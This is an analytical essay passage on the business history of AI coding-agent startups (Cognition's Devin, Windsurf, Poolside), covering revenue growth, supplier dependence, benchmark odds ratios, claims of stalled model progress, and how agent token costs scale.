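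An agent can therefore improve for a long time without being useful, and then become useful within a few months. That seems to have been tuliren's experience with Devin. In April 2025, four months after the disappointing test, tuliren (2025) compared Devin to three to five interns per engineer and called a $500 monthly subscription for personal projects a good investment. Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex.

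Better models from suppliers probably explain part of the change. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* found that Devin diagnosed the underlying cause of a fault more often with o1-preview than with GPT-4o. Users may also have learned which jobs to give Devin.

Revenue then grew very quickly. The table combines figures from Sacra's *Cognition*, SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026), Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and a December announcement by Cognition (2026).

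| Date | Run-rate revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 million | – |
| Mid-2025 | $73 million | $4 billion |
| September 2025 | – | about $10 billion |
| May 2026 | $492 million | $26 billion |
| September 2026 | almost $900 million | $48 billion |
| December 2026 | over $1.4 billion | $78 billion |

The figures from September 2025 on include Windsurf, which Cognition had bought that July, so they overstate Devin's own growth. Merged changes are a better measure of use. Customers merged 95% more of Devin's proposed changes per day in December 2026 than in September. Cognition also quotes a customer's engineer who calls a 10- to 15-fold gain in productivity "a lower bound". METR checked two claims of that size and found both overstated.

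Devin was about a year too early for tuliren, and Kite was at least six years too early for its founder's goal. An ordinary funding round can cover a one-year wait.

### Windsurf and its suppliers

Windsurf, then called Codeium, avoided Kite's mistake. Moy says its engineers built a prototype agent when GPT-3.5 was the best model available, but the agent's errors compounded and it kept going off track. They tried again with GPT-4 and it still wasn't good enough. Meanwhile, the company sold autocomplete and competed with Copilot on things that didn't depend on a better model, such as letting customers run the tool on their own servers.

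After about a year, the engineers connected a new Claude model to the same prototype, changed nothing else, and found that it worked. They released it about a month later, around the start of November 2024. Much of the prototype survived because they had built it around things that don't depend on the model, such as the information a task requires and the form of the finished work. Moy admits that they guessed wrong about many other parts.

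The new product made Windsurf dependent on Anthropic, which released its own coding agent a few months later. Windsurf responded by training a model, SWE-1, on data that included how its users worked with agents. According to the May 2025 launch post, *SWE-1* (now on Cognition's site), the model was roughly as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at using tools and cheaper to run. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been out since February, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May.

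Windsurf also gave some of its users SWE-1 without telling them which model they had. They kept nearly as many lines of its code as users kept from the best models. Windsurf conceded in its launch post that it had overfitted SWE-1 to the way people used its product. That may be fine for those users, but it makes the result weak evidence of how the model does on other work. An employee told VentureBeat that even on Windsurf's own benchmark, SWE-1 was "not objectively better than all the other models".

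The company's independence ended within ten weeks:

- In early May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.
- In early June, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said "It would be odd for us to sell Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to VentureBeat.
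- On 11 July, the OpenAI deal having lapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and some of the research staff. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports that Google took no stake in the company.
- Three days later, Cognition announced that it was buying the rest.

Windsurf's sale to OpenAI failed partly because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

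Windsurf had kept customers, and its new chief executive said that revenue from businesses was still doubling every quarter. But the company was vulnerable because one supplier could withdraw the model most of its customers preferred, and another could hire the people who might have built a replacement. Willison noted in *Introducing SWE-1.5* (October 2025) that SWE-1.5, the next model in the series, was built on somebody else's open model, which the company would not name.

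### Poolside trains its own models

Moy recalls that many companies of Windsurf's generation skipped the intermediate products. Some built for agents that would run alone for hours, and others set out to train a foundation model, a large general model that many products can share. Poolside chose to train its own models, so no supplier could cut off its access, but it needed far more money than a company that rents models.

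In October 2024, investors including Nvidia valued Poolside at $3 billion. It then planned to raise $2 billion at a $14 billion valuation, but that round collapsed in April 2026 after the cloud company CoreWeave left a joint data-centre project, according to The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1*. Poolside's customers are mainly governments, defence organisations and other heavily regulated bodies.

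Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) presents the model the company released in July. The table compares it with Claude Fable 5, one of the best models at the time. The last column gives Fable's odds of success divided by Laguna's.

| Benchmark | Laguna S 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 59.4% | 80.3% | 2.8 |
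| DeepSWE | 40.4% | 70.0% | 3.4 |

Poolside says it is close to the frontier on most benchmarks, but warns that scores bunch together as a benchmark gets easier, and cites DeepSWE as a test that still separates models. Its Laguna model trails the frontier by many more percentage points on DeepSWE than on the other two benchmarks. The gap is about the same on all three when measured in odds, so the scores on the other two make Laguna look closer to the frontier than it is.

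Laguna is impressive for its size. It uses only 8 billion of its 118 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each fragment of text, and a compressed version fits on one desktop machine, as Air Street Press' *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1* points out. That suits defence customers who can't send code to an outside company, but they are a much smaller market than Poolside would have had with the best coding model in the world.

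In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software Poolside uses to build models, and to offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff. Nvidia also invested $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). Poolside's three founders are staying, and the company can license the software to others. It plans to pass the $6 billion, twice what the company was worth in October 2024, on to its investors by the end of 2027.

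The bet therefore paid off financially, although Poolside's models never led. The value of the remaining company is less certain. After Nvidia made a similar $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq, investors valued what was left of Groq at $3.5 billion.

### Reports of a wall in late 2024

Founders also have to decide what to do when people say that models have stopped improving. According to the venture firm newsletter Air Street Press, there were "mounting arguments" in November 2024 that deep learning, the technique behind these models, was reaching its limits. The main argument was that making models larger no longer improved them much.

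This was probably a fair description of pretraining at OpenAI, since the company's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But labs had turned to reinforcement learning, and the speed-up that Epoch AI later found in time horizons began in October 2024, the month before the alarm. The longest time horizon roughly tripled over the next six months, from about 40 minutes for o1 to about two hours for o3.

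Coding startups did well over the same period. Windsurf released its agent that month, and Moy, who got an email from Anthropic's billing system for every $1,000 the company spent, saw the emails come faster and faster. Devin's revenue went from $1 million a year to $73 million between September 2024 and June 2025. These sales show that a founder who shelved an agent in November 2024 would have missed a good market, whether or not model progress had stalled. They don't prove that models were improving, because customers can take years to adopt an ability that already exists.

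### The reception of GPT-5

Many people had expected a leap from GPT-5 in August 2025 and took its modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing. Even a careful forecaster like Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be automated early. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about three for GPT-5. That is two doublings, though the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the true increase could be less than one doubling.

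| | Late 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best time horizon | about 40 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Six months later | about 2 hours | about 12 hours |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score | 49%, then about 64% in spring 2025 | about 75%, then just above 80% by the end of the year |
| Funding | OpenAI agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf in May 2025 | Cognition's valuation went from $4 billion in July to about $10 billion in September |
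| Revenue | Devin from $1 million to $73 million in nine months | Cognition from $73 million in June 2025 to $492 million in May 2026, with Windsurf added |
| Prices | Devin cost $500 a month in April 2025 | Cursor had just begun to limit computation instead of requests |

Someone who followed only SWE-bench could have kept believing in a slowdown until the end of 2025, because its scores were close to their ceiling. GPT-5 also looked weaker on METR's original tasks than on the revised ones.

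Cognition raised $400 million a month after GPT-5 came out, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation*. Investors may have agreed the terms earlier, and Cognition had just acquired Windsurf, so the higher valuation doesn't clearly show what investors thought of GPT-5. Usage is more informative. Weekly Devin sessions rose most steeply after March 2026, soon after the release of Opus 4.6.

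Both of these alarms were false, but a later one could be real, and a real stall would take time to recognise. If horizons double every 131 days, they should grow 2.6-fold in six months, which is just large enough to distinguish from the error on a single model. If they double every 212 days, they should grow 1.8-fold, which is too small to distinguish from that error. Three disappointing months are therefore little evidence of a stall, and a founder would need most of a year of flat measurements before concluding that the trend had ended.

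### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Startups whose agents work well can still lose money on them. Suppliers charge by the token, or fragment of text, and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling. But agents use far more tokens than chat does, and their use grows faster than the length of the job, because the scaffold resends all the text so far in every round. If the text starts with S tokens and each round adds a more, the model reads a total, over n rounds, of

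**n × S + a × n(n − 1)/2 tokens**

Suppose the starting text, S, is 5,000 tokens and each round adds a further 1,000, a. The model then reads 126,000 tokens in a 12-round repair and 5.45 million in a 100-round repair, which is 43 times as many tokens for about eight times as many rounds. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, the short repair costs 38 cents and the long one about $16. If the price then falls by 90%, the long repair still costs more than four times what the short one cost at the old price. Real bills rise less steeply, because suppliers discount text the model has just read and the scaffold summarises old text.

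Even if token use grew only in proportion to the length of the job, costs could rise every year. At a doubling time of 129 days, agents can do tasks 7.1 times as long after a year. If the computation needed for a given result halves every 7½ months, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, it falls to a third over the same year. A customer who always assigns the longest job an agent can do would then cost about 2.3 times as much to serve.

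A hypothetical startup has 1,000 customers who each pay $100 a month and cost $60 a month to serve, so it makes $40,000 a month before other expenses. A year later it has 3,000 customers paying the same price, but each costs $138 a month to serve. Monthly revenue has tripled to $300,000, but the company now loses $114,000 a month before other expenses.

Charging for computation instead of a flat fee avoids this, but then the customer pays for the agent's failures. The user tuliren spent $212 on ten tasks, only one of which fully succeeded. Charging this way is also hard while a supplier sells its own agent at a flat price and lets heavy users consume computation worth several times that price. Another way to cut costs is to train a smaller model, even if it isn't the best available. When Windsurf launched SWE-1, it temporarily let paying users use the model without spending credits, which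 it could hardly have afforded to do with Claude.

Cognition is growing fast but also spending heavily, as The Information reported in August 2026 under the headline *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*. The company raised more than $6 billion in three rounds between May and December, over four times its yearly run-rate revenue, though companies also raise money simply because investors offer good terms. In December it said it had made Devin's sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient. If that means they are 40% cheaper to run, and costs per customer otherwise grow 2.3-fold a year, that growth would cancel the saving in about seven months.
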